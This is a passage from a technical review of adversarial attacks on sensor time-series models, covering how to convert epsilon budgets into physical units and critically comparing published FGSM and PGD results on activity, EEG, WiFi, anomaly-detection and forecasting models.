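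The instrument's own limits, converted into scaled units, solve both problems. For a z-scored channel with a mean of 0.1 g and a standard deviation of 0.3 g, the limits of −2 g and 2 g become −7 and 6.33. No genuine reading lies outside them, so clipping to them never alters the original window. They also provide an upper end for ε when checking that accuracy falls to zero under a very large budget, because an attacker who can change every channel of an accelerometer model by the full 4 g can replace any window with any other.

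Rounding the altered readings to the nearest converter step matters much less. At ±2 g it changes each reading by at most 0.03 mg, or about 0.3% of the z-score budget.

### Longer windows and faster sampling

Two studies can use the same sensor, scaling and ε but give the attacker different numbers of readings to change. Sampling at 200 readings a second instead of 50 increases a nine-channel, 2.56-second window from 1,152 numbers to 4,608. The attack's effect on a linear score would quadruple under the formula εmn if the weights stayed the same size. Under Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' square-root rule, it would only double.

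Their main experiment resembles a change of sampling rate. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, which adds inputs but no information. They trained a separate network for each size, with the same number of weights and a very similar structure. The largest images have 64 times as many inputs as the originals, so the theory predicts an eightfold increase in the sum of the absolute slopes. In the trained networks, this sum did grow in proportion to the square root of the number of inputs, and vulnerability grew with it. Accuracy on unaltered images was the same at every size, so measuring it would not have revealed the increase in vulnerability.

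As Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used larger budgets in PGD training, vulnerability depended less on image size, but accuracy on unaltered images had begun to fall by the time the dependence almost disappeared. At a given accuracy, networks for all four image sizes, from 32 pixels up, could reach about the same vulnerability.

Applying these results to sensors requires caution. The budget in the image-size tests was 0.08% of the pixel range, a fifth of one brightness step, and the linear approximation works best for such tiny changes. A faster sensor can also record quicker movements rather than just repeating its readings, and that extra detail may help. In a test by the same researchers, PGD-trained networks achieved a better balance of accuracy and robustness on photographs with 256 pixels per side than on smaller versions of the same photographs. Sampling faster than the activity requires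 is therefore likely to reduce robustness, but sampling fast enough to capture useful detail may be worth that loss.

Noise also rises with the sampling rate, because the sensor's filter lets through a wider band of frequencies. The BMI270's accelerometer noise is 0.75 mg at 50 readings a second and 1.51 mg at 200. If an analyst sets ε at ten times the noise, the faster rate doubles the budget. It also gives the model four times as many inputs for the same stretch of movement, which doubles the effect again under the square-root rule, so the attack could shift the model's output about four times as far. A fair comparison of two sampling rates requires fixing the budget in g and measuring the smallest successful ε on the same stretches of movement at both rates.

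Lengthening the window at the same sampling rate has a less predictable effect. A 5-second walking window contains more strides than a 2.56-second one, so the evidence for "walking" may grow as fast as the attacker's ability to hide it. If only one moment in the window matters, such as the impact of a fall, the extra readings add more to the attacker's ability than to the evidence.

An attacker may also control only some of the readings. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) studies attacks that can change an ImageNet-sized image only along a limited number of directions. In a nine-channel window of 1,152 numbers, an attack on the gyroscope alone can change 384. If all the weights are about the same size, this attack can shift a linear score only a third as far as an attack on all nine channels at the same ε, so a model's resistance to it is weak evidence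 that the model would resist the full attack.

L2 budgets also need to be adjusted for the number of values in the input. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues multiply the per-value limit by the square root of that number. A per-value limit of 0.0314 becomes an L2 budget of 1.06 for 1,152 values and 2.13 for 4,608. This scaling also keeps the ratio of signal size to perturbation size roughly constant. Keeping the L2 budget at 1.06 for the longer input would halve the typical change per value.

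### Budgets in published work

Some papers on medical and wearable sensors give budgets that can't be converted. Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2024), in *VNN*, altered trained networks to make their robustness easier to prove. They tested budgets up to these maximums:

| Data | Task | Numbers per input | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Recognising digits | 784 | 0.1 |
| CHB-MIT, brain signals (EEG) | Detecting epileptic seizures | 2,048 | 0.01 |
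| MIT-BIH, heart signals (ECG) | Detecting irregular heartbeats | 320 | 0.2 |

The heart budget is 20 times the brain budget, but the heart models may not withstand physical changes 20 times as large. The paper's description of the datasets gives sampling rates but no units or scaling for the signals, so a budget of 0.2 could mean 0.2 millivolts, a fifth of the channel's range or a fifth of its standard deviation.

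Baninajjar and colleagues chose the ranges according to how robust the networks were. That suited their aim of comparing each network with its altered version on the same data, because a useful graph has to cover the budgets at which the proofs begin to fail. But a range chosen this way can't show how much change a heart monitor ought to tolerate. The paper also calls the input budget δ and uses ε for a limit on how far values inside the network may move while the network is being altered, so a search for "ε" would find the wrong quantity.

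Alemany and Pissinou (2020), in *The Dilemma Between Data Transformations and Adversarial Robustness*, attacked a recurrent network trained on one person's data from MHealth, a dataset of body movements and vital signs. They named the L-infinity norm and used an L-infinity version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, with budgets from 0 to 1. However, they described ε as a limit on the sum of all the changes. Limiting the sum of the absolute changes uses a different norm, L1.

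The dataset has 22 features at each moment. With ε = 1, an L-infinity budget lets each feature change by up to 1, for a total of up to 22, whereas an L1 budget limits the total change to 1, or about 0.045 per feature if spread evenly. The named norm and the software are both L-infinity, so the explanation is probably a mistake.

Even so, the budget is hard to interpret, because Alemany and Pissinou mention normalising the data but don't give a formula in their description of the experiment. They call budgets up to 1 small and expect the altered trends to look identical to the originals. Under min-max scaling to 0–1, a budget of 1 covers a channel's whole training range, so a flat line could become any curve within that range. Under z-score scaling, a budget of 1 is one standard deviation, or 0.3 g in the accelerometer example.

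Audio researchers often state a budget in decibels relative to the recording. One common measure is 20 × log₁₀(largest change / largest signal value). At −20 dB the largest change is 10% of the signal's peak, at −40 dB it is 1%, and a change of 8/255 of the peak is about −30 dB. Decibels suit sound because people hear loudness roughly in ratios and a loud sound can mask a quiet one, but they suit accelerometers less well. In a sitting window, total acceleration peaks at about 1 g because of gravity, so a −30 dB budget allows a change of about 0.032 g. Body acceleration, which excludes gravity, might peak at 0.01 g in the same window, so the same budget would allow only 0.0003 g, less than half of the BMI270's noise. Some papers use average power instead of peaks, so a decibel budget is ambiguous unless the formula is given.

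### What a paper should report

A reader can interpret an ε on sensor data only if the paper also gives the following:

1. **The norm and the input it applies to.** The attack may change raw readings, scaled readings or summary features.
2. **The scaling formula and its constants.** These are the minimum and maximum or the mean and standard deviation of each channel, and the data used to compute them: the training set, one person or one window.
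3. **The budget in physical units, for each channel.** This is the most useful item, because readers can compare it directly with other studies.
4. **The sensor's range, noise and offset.** The noise should be for the sampling rate and range setting used in the study.
5. **The number of values the attack may change.** This depends on the window length, the sampling rate and the channels under attack.
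6. **The clipping limits,** or a statement that there were none.
7. **The reason for choosing this ε.** For example, it might match the offset between two devices, or be a change that a clinician agrees would not alter the diagnosis.

A paper could report most of this in a few sentences. For the running example, it could write: "PGD changed all 768 readings in each window (three acceleration and three rotation channels, 128 readings each at 50 Hz), after z-score scaling with training-set standard deviations of 0.3 g and 30°/s. The L-infinity budget of 0.0314 equals 0.0094 g (12.5 times the sensor's noise) for acceleration and 0.94°/s (21 times the noise) for rotation. We clipped all readings to the instrument's limits of ±2 g and ±250°/s."

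## Experiments with FGSM and PGD on sensor time series

Sensor models fail under FGSM and PGD much as image classifiers do. How to interpret a failure depends on the kind of model and the size of the budget, which the studies below give in scaled units or with no unit. An attack on a classifier succeeds if it changes the label, but a forecast nearly always changes a little when its input does, so researchers have to decide how large an error counts as a failure.

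### One network on 85 datasets (2019)

In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019) ran an early broad test on the UCR archive, a public collection of time-series classification problems. They trained a residual network with nine convolutional layers on each of 85 datasets, including engine noise, food spectra and household electricity use. They then attacked the test series with FGSM and the basic iterative method, which is PGD without the random start, both at ε = 0.1. On average, FGSM lowered accuracy by 43.2% and the iterative attack by 56.89%, apparently in percentage points.

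The paper sets ε to 0.1 by analogy with image papers and doesn't state how the series were scaled. If each series had a standard deviation of 1, the budget would be a tenth of a standard deviation, but the paper doesn't give enough information to convert this into physical units.

On FordA, a dataset of engine-noise recordings with 500 readings each, FGSM stopped working at larger values of ε, while the iterative attack brought accuracy down to almost zero. This is the overshooting problem seen earlier on images. At ε = 0.1, FGSM lowered accuracy by 57.9% and the iterative attack lowered it by 70.2%.

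Short series were harder to attack. ItalyPowerDemand, whose series have only 24 readings, was the second-hardest dataset for both attacks, and one example series needed an ε of at least 0.3. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues attribute this to the attacker having fewer values to change, which fits the theory that vulnerability grows with input length. But this is weak evidence for the theory, because the datasets differ in much more than length. Three simulated datasets were also among the six hardest to attack.

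The attacks pushed each series away from the label the network had predicted, not from the true label. If that prediction was wrong, the attack can accidentally correct it. This may be why neither attack lowered accuracy on DiatomSizeReduction, where the network was only 30% accurate before the attacks.

The altered series also fooled a second network that had a different design but was trained on the same data. Its accuracy fell by 38.2% on the FGSM examples and by 42.8% on the iterative ones, so an attacker didn't need access to the target network's weights.

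### Wearable sensors and transfer between body positions (2020)

Sah and Ghasemzadeh tested activity classifiers on windows of 128 three-axis accelerometer readings, or 384 numbers per window. They min-max scaled the data to the range −1 to 1, so ε = 0.1 is 5% of a channel's range and ε = 0.9 is 45%. For a channel that runs from −2 g to 2 g, these budgets would be 0.2 g and 1.8 g.

They built adversarial examples on a convolutional network trained on UCI-HAR and then gave them to a network of the same design trained on MHealth, a dataset from other people and other devices. The table gives the share of successful untargeted attacks:

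| Attack | Network under attack | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | UCI-HAR | 74.1% | 84.2% | 87.7% | 89.7% |
| Basic iterative method | UCI-HAR | 86.9% | 96.9% | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| FGSM | MHealth | 0.1% | 0.9% | 12.0% | 36.2% |
| Basic iterative method | MHealth | 0.2% | 0.6% | 8.0% | 25.8% |

The iterative attack was stronger on the network that supplied its gradients, but FGSM transferred better to other models at the two larger budgets. The same thing happened at ε = 0.5 when the attacks perturbed 45 summary features instead of raw readings. On a dataset recorded during daily life, FGSM examples built on a neural network fooled a support vector machine 70.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the iterative ones. The iterative attack probably transfers less well because its many small steps fit the perturbation more closely to one network's weaknesses.

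MHealth volunteers wore sensors on the chest, right wrist and left ankle, so Sah and Ghasemzadeh could also test transfer between body positions:

| Examples built on | Network under attack | Its accuracy on the unaltered windows | Highest untargeted success | Highest success at forcing "sitting" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | Ankle | 18.75% | About 40% | Almost 0% |
| Wrist | Chest | 23.58% | Over 90% | About 80% |
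| Ankle | Wrist | 19.89% | About 98% | 0% |

The third column makes the others hard to interpret. A network trained on ankle data misclassified about 81% of the chest windows with no attack, so wearing the device in the wrong place did more harm than many of the attacks. The paper's formula for success divides errors by all samples, so the score should start at 81%, yet the reported scores run from 0% to 40%. They probably leave out the windows that the second network misclassified before the attack, in which case they describe less than a quarter of the data.

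Sah and Ghasemzadeh suggest that attacks transfer better between sensors that are close together on the body. This fits the targeted results but not the untargeted ones, where success was highest between the ankle and the wrist.

### Brain signals and WiFi signals (2022)

In *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Chen and Wu (2022) attacked three convolutional networks that classify EEG, the electrical signals recorded from the scalp. One dataset had two classes and 56 channels, and the other had four classes and 22 channels. After standardising the signals, they ran FGSM and a 30-step PGD with a step size of 0.01. Both attacks used ε = 0.1, which is about a tenth of a standard deviation.

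Accuracy on the original signals was only 66% to 68% on the first dataset and 44% to 45% on the second. Both attacks lowered it to 0.13% or less for every network on both datasets. Because both attacks bring accuracy so close to zero at this budget, the results don't show whether PGD or FGSM is stronger on EEG.

The third attack, Carlini–Wagner, suggests that the budget was much larger than necessary. It looks for a small L2 change, and it also brought accuracy to almost zero. On the first dataset, its changes to one network's inputs had an average L2 size of 1.16, compared with 12.07 for FGSM. Each input has 56 × 260 = 14,560 numbers, so 1.16 corresponds to a typical change of about 0.01 per value, a tenth of the FGSM budget. Some values may have changed by more, up to the limit of 0.1. Measuring the smallest successful ε for each recording would have distinguished between the attacks and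 networks that all scored zero here.

Chen and Wu also tested FGSM examples built on substitute networks, which they trained on a different person's recordings using labels from the target network. On the two-class dataset, the results depended on the design of the substitute:

| Network under attack | Original signals | Examples from EEGNet | Examples from ShallowCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 65.9% | 13.5% | 58.1% |
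| DeepCNN | 66.5% | 27.5% | 60.0% |
| ShallowCNN | 68.2% | 54.8% | 34.6% |

An attacker who correctly guessed the target network's design lowered its accuracy substantially, but one who used ShallowCNN to attack either of the other networks lowered accuracy by less than eight points.

WiFi sensing infers what a person is doing from the way their body disturbs radio signals between two routers. Yang, Zou and Xie (2022), in *SecureSense*, recorded six activities with three antenna pairs, 114 frequencies and 500 time steps, which gives 171,000 numbers per input. They tested an ordinary convolutional network with FGSM and with random Gaussian noise:

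| FGSM ε | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.6% | 71.2% | 35.6% | 14.8% | 9.8% | 4.5% |

Accuracy was still 95.1% with Gaussian noise at a weight of 0.1, and 91.3% at 0.5. The weight multiplies noise whose standard deviation the paper doesn't give, so it isn't strictly comparable with ε. Even so, the gap between accuracy under noise and accuracy under attack is large enough to suggest that crafted changes do far more harm than noise of a similar size, as Szegedy and colleagues found on digits. The paper also doesn't give the signals' scaling, so the physical size of these budgets is unknown.

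Yang and colleagues then limited FGSM to part of the input, using a second dataset in which the network identifies twelve people by their walk. At ε = 0.3, attacking a single frequency lowered accuracy only from 90.8% to 90.3%, while attacking one of the three antennas lowered it to 49.5%. The linear formula εmn fits the antenna results fairly well. It predicts that attacking one antenna, a third of the values, at 0.3 does as much damage as attacking all three at 0.1, and the measured accuracies were 49.5% and 43.6%. With one antenna at 0.15 and all three at 0.05, accuracy was 74.0% and 65.0%.

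SecureSense, the defence proposed in the same paper, trains the network to give consistent answers on original, noisy and FGSM-altered inputs. It kept 80.3% accuracy on the activity data at ε = 0.3. But the main results include no PGD test, so they can't rule out catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy was also higher under FGSM at ε = 0.05 (98.9%) than with no attack (98.1%), which is a small warning sign because it matches the pattern that Kurakin and colleagues called label leaking.

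### One step compared with ten (2026)

A more recent comparison of one-step and multi-step attacks comes from Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026), in *GENADA*. Their own method trains a second neural network to generate perturbations, so that a new attack needs no gradient from the target. They tested it on three two-class datasets from the UCR archive, with series of 144 to 235 readings, and three kinds of classifier: a recurrent network (LSTM), a transformer (PatchTST) and a convolutional network (ResCNN). The baselines were FGSM and ten steps of iterative FGSM, another name for the basic iterative method. The table gives the fooling rate, the share of series whose predicted label changed:

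| Dataset | Classifier | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | Better of the two generator attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons | LSTM | 36.1% | 11.3% | 67.4% |
| PowerCons | PatchTST | 38.2% | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| PowerCons | ResCNN | 38.2% | 88.7% | 74.4% |
| GunPoint | LSTM | 53.3% | 82.0% | 77.3% |
| GunPoint | PatchTST | 87.6% | 96.9% | 90.7% |
| GunPoint | ResCNN | 6.4% | 98.9% | 87.3% |
| Strawberry | LSTM | 82.4% | 87.3% | 78.9% |
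| Strawberry | PatchTST | 62.9% | 89.3% | 95.1% |
| Strawberry | ResCNN | 22.7% | 96.9% | 97.3% |

The ten-step attack did better than the single-step attack in eight of the nine cases, sometimes by a wide margin. On GunPoint, FGSM changed only 6.4% of the convolutional network's predictions, while iterative FGSM changed 98.9%. Someone who tested the network with FGSM alone might have called it robust.

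The LSTM on PowerCons is the exception. Iterative FGSM changed 11.3% of its predictions, fewer than FGSM did, while a generator attack changed 67.4%. The iterative attack probably got stuck, so the 11.3% figure is weak evidence that the LSTM is robust. The paper does not report running PGD with a random start.

The fooling rate counts every changed label, including changes from wrong to right, so it is not an error rate. With two classes, changing a wrong label always corrects it.

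Baronov and colleagues used budgets between 0.3 and 0.4 on normalised data but don't say how they normalised it. Under z-scoring, those budgets are about a third of a standard deviation. Under min-max scaling to 0–1, they are 30% to 40% of the channel's range, close to the point where an attacker could flatten every series into the same line. The fooling rates would be much less surprising under min-max scaling.

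### Anomaly detectors (2022)

An anomaly detector typically learns what normal data look like, gives each new stretch of readings a score, such as its prediction error, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Tariq, Le and Woo (2022), in *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability*, attacked three such detectors on z-scored data at ε = 0.1, or a tenth of a standard deviation. Their PGD took 40 steps of 0.1, so each step was as large as the whole budget, and smaller steps might have made the attack more effective.

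The results below are F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that were right (precision) with the share of anomalies found (recall). In the last column, the attackers ran PGD on a simpler model of their own and transferred the result:

| Detector | Data | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCRED | Synthetic | 0.890 | 0.493 | 0.492 | 0.655 |
| MTAD-GAT | Mars rover | 0.950 | 0.719 | 0.687 | 0.727 |
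| MTAD-GAT | Soil-moisture satellite | 0.894 | 0.804 | 0.775 | 0.815 |
| MTAD-GAT | Computer servers | 0.999 | 0.803 | 0.665 | 0.749 |

PGD did more damage than FGSM in every row, though the difference on the synthetic data was negligible. On the server data, PGD transferred from another model did more damage than FGSM with full access to the detector.

The precision and recall reported for MSCRED don't match the paper's description of the results. Tariq and colleagues write that the attacked detector flagged every reading as an anomaly. Only about 1.1% of the synthetic data are anomalies, so a detector that flags everything would have a recall of 1 and a precision of about 0.01. Under FGSM, the paper reports a recall of 0.500 and a precision of 0.487. The plotted anomaly scores, which stay above the threshold under both attacks, are easier to interpret than the F1 scores.

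The third detector, CLMPPCA, monitored a working South Korean satellite. Across ten subsystems, FGSM increased its prediction errors 3- to 30-fold, and PGD increased them 5- to 42-fold. The developers reproduced the attack on the deployed system, which was offline while they looked for a defence.

These attacks maximise the prediction error, so they tend to cause false alarms. To hide a real fault, a perturbation must instead keep the error below the threshold. Tariq and colleagues list both goals, but their clearest results concern false alarms. An operator mainly worried about missed faults would need a separate test.

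### Foundation models for forecasting (2025)

A time-series foundation model learns from a large collection of series and can then forecast a new one without further training. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks on six of these models, using eight datasets that cover traffic, energy, weather, sales, births and computer operations. In the main tests, each model received 128 past readings, and the attacker could change the most recent 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of them.

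PGD took 300 steps of 0.05. It needs gradients, and two of the models, Chronos and TabPFN-TS, convert their inputs into discrete categories, which blocks them. Zhang and colleagues therefore also used SimBA, which tries random changes, keeps those that help and needs only the model's forecasts. The table gives the lowest and highest result across the eight datasets. A value of 1 means that the attack doubled the forecast error:

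| Model | Increase under PGD | Increase under SimBA |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 14.59 to 48.79 | 0.96 to 3.99 |
| Moirai | 0.31 to 1.63 | 0.06 to 0.72 |
| UniTS | 0.06 to 1.46 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
| TimeMoE | 0.04 to 0.81 | 0.37 to 1.60 |
| Chronos | Not possible | 0.05 to 1.11 |
| TabPFN-TS | Not possible | 0.52 to 2.50 |

TimesFM was among the most accurate models on unaltered data and by far the most fragile under PGD. SimBA did more damage to TimeMoE than PGD did on all eight datasets, which is a sign of gradient masking. Zhang and colleagues suggest that TimeMoE's gating, which sends each input to only some parts of the network, disrupts the gradients. TimeMoE's apparent resistance to PGD therefore isn't evidence of robustness. The results for Chronos and TabPFN-TS aren't either, because those models were tested only with the weaker attack.

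The attackers also tried to steer forecasts towards chosen shapes. PGD moved TimesFM's forecasts 58% to 80% of the way towards targets that flipped, halved, doubled or tilted the original forecast. For some other models and targets, the forecast ended up further from the target than it began. Leaving the input alone would have done better, so the search failed in those cases.

Lengthening the input from 128 to 512 readings raised the error under PGD more than sevenfold when the attacker could change half of the readings, although longer inputs improved accuracy without an attack. Readings close to the start of the forecast were the most sensitive.

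The budget is the hardest part of this study to interpret. Zhang and colleagues tested ε from 0.25 to 1 and, as they describe it, multiplied ε by the variance of the input. Variance is in squared units, so the permitted change depends on the unit of the data. For example, an accelerometer series with a standard deviation of 0.3 g has a variance of 0.09, so ε = 1 permits a change of 0.09 g. In metres per second squared, the same series has a variance of about 8.7, so ε = 1 permits a change of 8.7 m/s², or 0.88 g, which is almost ten times as much.

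The fixed PGD step of 0.05 makes this worse, because it exceeds the budget for the series in g, which is only about 0.02 at ε = 0.25. The problem disappears if the software standardised each series before the attack, because the variance is then 1. The budgets would then range from a quarter of a standard deviation to one standard deviation, which is large by any of the measures used so far.

### MorphStrata and an FGSM that mostly adds noise (2026)

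Bhardwaj, Doshi and colleagues (2026), in *MorphStrata*, tested a defence for forecasting models. They made many copies of a trained transformer, added random noise to the weights of one kind of layer in each, and retrained the copies on adversarial examples. Each forecast is the average of the outputs from a random selection of copies. The data included hourly weather from Jena in Germany and the energy use of household appliances. They scaled the inputs to 0–1 and used ε from 0.1 to 0.5.

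What the paper calls FGSM is a different attack from the one Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It first adds uniform random noise of up to ε to every value and then takes a single gradient step of 0.02, whatever the budget. At ε = 0.5, the noise can be 25 times as large as the step. Raising ε therefore adds noise but doesn't lengthen the part of the attack that uses the gradient. The basic iterative method in the same paper takes ten steps of ε/10 and does scale with the budget. These are the root-mean-square errors (RMSE) of the undefended model:

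| ε | Appliances, "FGSM" | Appliances, iterative | Jena, "FGSM" | Jena, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.104 | 0.306 | 0.073 | 0.128 |
| 0.2 | 0.104 | 1.039 | 0.098 | 0.220 |
| 0.3 | 0.105 | 2.058 | 0.119 | 0.302 |
| 0.5 | 0.107 | 3.865 | 0.159 | 0.434 |

On the appliance data, a fivefold increase in ε raised the error under "FGSM" by less than 3%, while the error under the iterative attack grew more than twelvefold. The comparison is mostly between random noise and an optimised attack, so it doesn't show how much stronger ten steps are than one. On a synthetic series with strong daily cycles, the error under "FGSM" fell from 0.169 to 0.161 as ε grew.

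The paper also reports results for PGD, which it describes as the iterative attack with a random start. On the Jena data, the undefended model's error under PGD matches its error under the iterative attack to five decimal places at all four budgets. This is hard to reconcile with a random start. Ten steps of ε/10 move a value by at most ε, so a value that starts at −ε can rise only to its original value, while one that starts at its original value can reach +ε. The two columns shouldn't be treated as independent evidence.

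An RMSE of 3.865 is nearly four times the range of the appliance training data. Limiting forecasts to that range would have prevented most of this error.

The defence reduced this error by 97.97%, to 0.079. The error barely rose with the budget, from 0.0781 at ε = 0.1 to 0.0786 at ε = 0.5. On data scaled to 0–1, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every input window into the same flat line. A forecaster without randomness would then give the same forecast every time, so its RMSE could not be lower than the standard deviation of the values it has to forecast. Either that standard deviation is above 0.079 and the attack was too weak, or it is below 0.079 and a model that ignores its inputs would have done as well.

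The results tables omit both this standard deviation and the errors without an attack, so a reader can't tell which explanation is right. Bhardwaj and colleagues leave attacks designed specifically against their defence to future work. The defence also did worse than no defence on the Jena data under "FGSM". At ε = 0.5, the error was 0.303 with the defence and 0.159 without it.

### Choosing a success threshold

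The minimal successful epsilon for a forecast can change a lot with the tolerance, the error that counts as success for the attacker. The next table applies four tolerances to the undefended MorphStrata model under the iterative attack. It gives the smallest tested ε at which the average error exceeds the tolerance:

| RMSE that counts as success | Appliances | Jena weather |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
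| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | Above 0.5 |

These are averages over a test set. A histogram would need the same calculation for each input window, and a finer grid of budgets.

A tolerance in physical units, such as 2 °C or 50 watts, is usually the clearest choice because people who use the forecast can judge it. A tolerance relative to the original error is riskier. Zhang and colleagues warn that their relative measure can exaggerate an attack when the original error is very small. Fairly close relative scores can also correspond to very different errors. TimesFM's error on the US births data was about 2% of the average value, so a thirtyfold increase brings it to roughly 60%. Its error on the solar data started at 36%, so a 49-fold increase brings it to about 18 times the average value.

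The analyst must also choose whether to compare the attacked forecast with the true future value or with the original forecast. Some forecasts miss the true value by more than the tolerance before any attack, and these should be plotted in a separate bar, like images that a classifier gets wrong from the start. Comparing with the original forecast starts every input at zero error, but it measures stability rather than accuracy. Where a forecast triggers an action, such as starting a backup generator, the simplest definition of a successful attack is one that changes the action, which treats the forecaster as a classifier.

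An anomaly detector uses a threshold to assign labels, so the choice of threshold affects whether an attack changes the label. For one subsystem of the Korean satellite, the average prediction error was 0.025 without an attack, 0.306 under FGSM and 0.688 under PGD. At ε = 0.1, both attacks would typically cause a false alarm if the threshold were 0.2, only PGD would if it were 0.5, and neither would if it were 0.7. The analyst should fix the threshold before the attack and plot false alarms and missed faults in separate histograms. CLMPPCA bases its threshold on a moving average, so a long attack may shift the threshold if that average includes attacked readings.

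### Which budgets can be compared

| Study | Task | Scaling | ε | Size of the budget | Multi-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ismail Fawaz and colleagues | Classification | Not stated | 0.1 | Unknown | Iterative, library defaults |
| Sah and Ghasemzadeh | Classification | Min-max, −1 to 1 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 5% to 45% of the range | Iterative |
| Tariq and colleagues | Anomaly detection | Z-score | 0.1 | 0.1 standard deviations | PGD, 40 steps of 0.1 |
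| Chen and Wu | Classification | Standardised | 0.1 | About 0.1 standard deviations | PGD, 30 steps of 0.01 |
| Yang and colleagues | Classification | Not stated | 0.05 to 0.3 | Unknown | None in the main results |
| Zhang and colleagues | Forecasting | ε times the variance | 0.25 to 1 | Depends on the unit | PGD, 300 steps of 0.05 |
| Baronov and colleagues | Classification | Normalised, method not stated | 0.3 to 0.4 | Unknown | Iterative, 10 steps |
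| Bhardwaj and colleagues | Forecasting | Min-max, 0 to 1 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 10% to 50% of the range | Iterative and PGD, 10 steps of ε/10 |

Six of the eight studies tested ε = 0.1, but their budgets differed because they scaled their data differently. On an accelerometer channel that runs from −1.0 g to 1.5 g with a standard deviation of 0.3 g, an ε of 0.1 is 0.03 g after z-scoring, 0.125 g after min-max scaling to −1 to 1, and 0.25 g after min-max scaling to 0–1. Ranking the models in these papers by their accuracy at ε = 0.1 would therefore be meaningless.

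Comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons between studies, because the data, scaling and budget stay the same. Results from the 85-dataset study, the anomaly detectors and GENADA all support the conclusion that multi-step attacks usually cause more errors than single-step attacks. The EEG and anomaly detection studies used similar budgets relative to the standard deviation, but their results aren't comparable because one measured accuracy and the other measured F1 scores and prediction errors.

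The many successful attacks in these studies are firm evidence that the models are vulnerable at the budgets tested. They don't show that the budgets are small. On the example channel, even 0.03 g is 40 times the BMI270's noise and more than its typical offset of 0.02 g. Several papers describe the changes as imperceptible or hard to see, and support this with example plots. The experiments also don't show that an attacker could produce the changes, because the software altered the stored numbers directly.

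The usual image budget of 8/255, or 0.031, is smaller than any ε in the table, so these results don't show how often FGSM or PGD would succeed at that value. The Carlini–Wagner attack on EEG, which typically changed each reading by 0.01 standard deviations, is the best hint that some sensor models would fail at 0.031 too.

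## What observers notice, what attackers can inject, and limits proposed instead of epsilon

Researchers can run trials with people to check whether adversarial perturbations are hard to notice, and run tests on hardware to check whether an attacker could produce them in a working sensor. Because of doubts on both points, some researchers have proposed replacing the epsilon box with limits designed for time series.

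### People looking at altered images

People can usually see an 8/255 perturbation if they know what to look for. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, recruited 330 people online and showed each 50 bird pictures of 224 × 224 pixels. These were ten photographs, each shown in its original form and in adversarial versions at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Before starting, participants saw one original beside an 8/255 version and another beside a 1/255 version.

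Viewers in the trial had to decide whether someone had altered each picture. They did poorly at the smallest budgets, but from 4/255 upwards they recognised altered pictures more often than not, and at 8/255 they were right over 80% of the time. RobustBench uses 4/255 for ImageNet photographs, which are typically about the same size as the trial's pictures, so most forewarned viewers would notice changes at that budget. The trial didn't include the tiny CIFAR-10 images for which 8/255 is standard.

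Normally trained networks fail at epsilons well below the visible range. On the same bird dataset, AutoAttack with an epsilon of 1/255 cut one such network's accuracy from 73.7% to 0.15%. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that small budgets deserve more attention, because a human operator could catch many of the larger changes.

That argument holds only if an operator looks at every input and suspects tampering. The participants had seen examples, and four out of five of their pictures were altered. Someone who answered "altered" every time would have caught every adversarial picture, so the detection rates mean little without the false alarm rate on the originals, which the study also plots. The trial measured whether people could see the change, and they didn't have to name the bird. The standard budgets are based on a different rule, that the change mustn't alter the true label.

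### What FGSM does to a plotted signal

People see sensor readings only when they are plotted, so whether a perturbation is visible depends on the plot's scale. If 400 pixels of screen height cover 4 g, the z-score budget of 0.0094 g moves the line by about one pixel, and the full-range budget of 0.125 g moves it by 12 or 13. If the viewer zooms in so that the same height covers 0.5 g, the smaller budget moves the line by 7 or 8 pixels.

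The shape of the change matters too. Because FGSM moves every reading by the full ε and neighbouring readings often have slopes of the same sign, it tends to lift one stretch of the curve by ε and lower the next by ε, which looks like a square wave added to the signal. This example has six consecutive readings and an ε of 0.03 g. The last column gives a step of the same L2 size that is proportional to the slope:

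| Slope of the loss | FGSM change | Proportional change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | +0.030 g | +0.040 g |
| 0.10 | +0.030 g | +0.013 g |
| 0.02 | +0.030 g | +0.003 g |
| −0.01 | −0.030 g | −0.001 g |
| −0.20 | −0.030 g | −0.027 g |
| −0.40 | −0.030 g | −0.054 g |

FGSM adds a 0.06 g jump between the third and fourth readings, where the loss hardly responds to the input. The proportional step avoids the jump but moves the first and last readings outside the L-infinity box.

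Gu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification*, designed an attack called SFAttack to avoid these visible steps. It concentrates on the shapelet, the short stretch of a series that best separates one class from the others, and changes the rest only a tenth as much. It then splits the perturbation into slow and fast oscillations, deletes the slowest quarter and enlarges what remains until the L2 size is the same as before. The table gives results for one of the three classifiers they attacked, a convolutional network called InceptionTime:

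| Data | Attack | Success rate | L2 size | Size of the slow part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart signals | FGSM | 78.3% | 17.91 | 5.17 |
| Heart signals | PGD | 84.1% | 14.78 | 5.81 |
| Heart signals | SFAttack | 82.6% | 13.25 | 2.41 |
| Gestures | FGSM | 72.5% | 20.78 | 5.13 |
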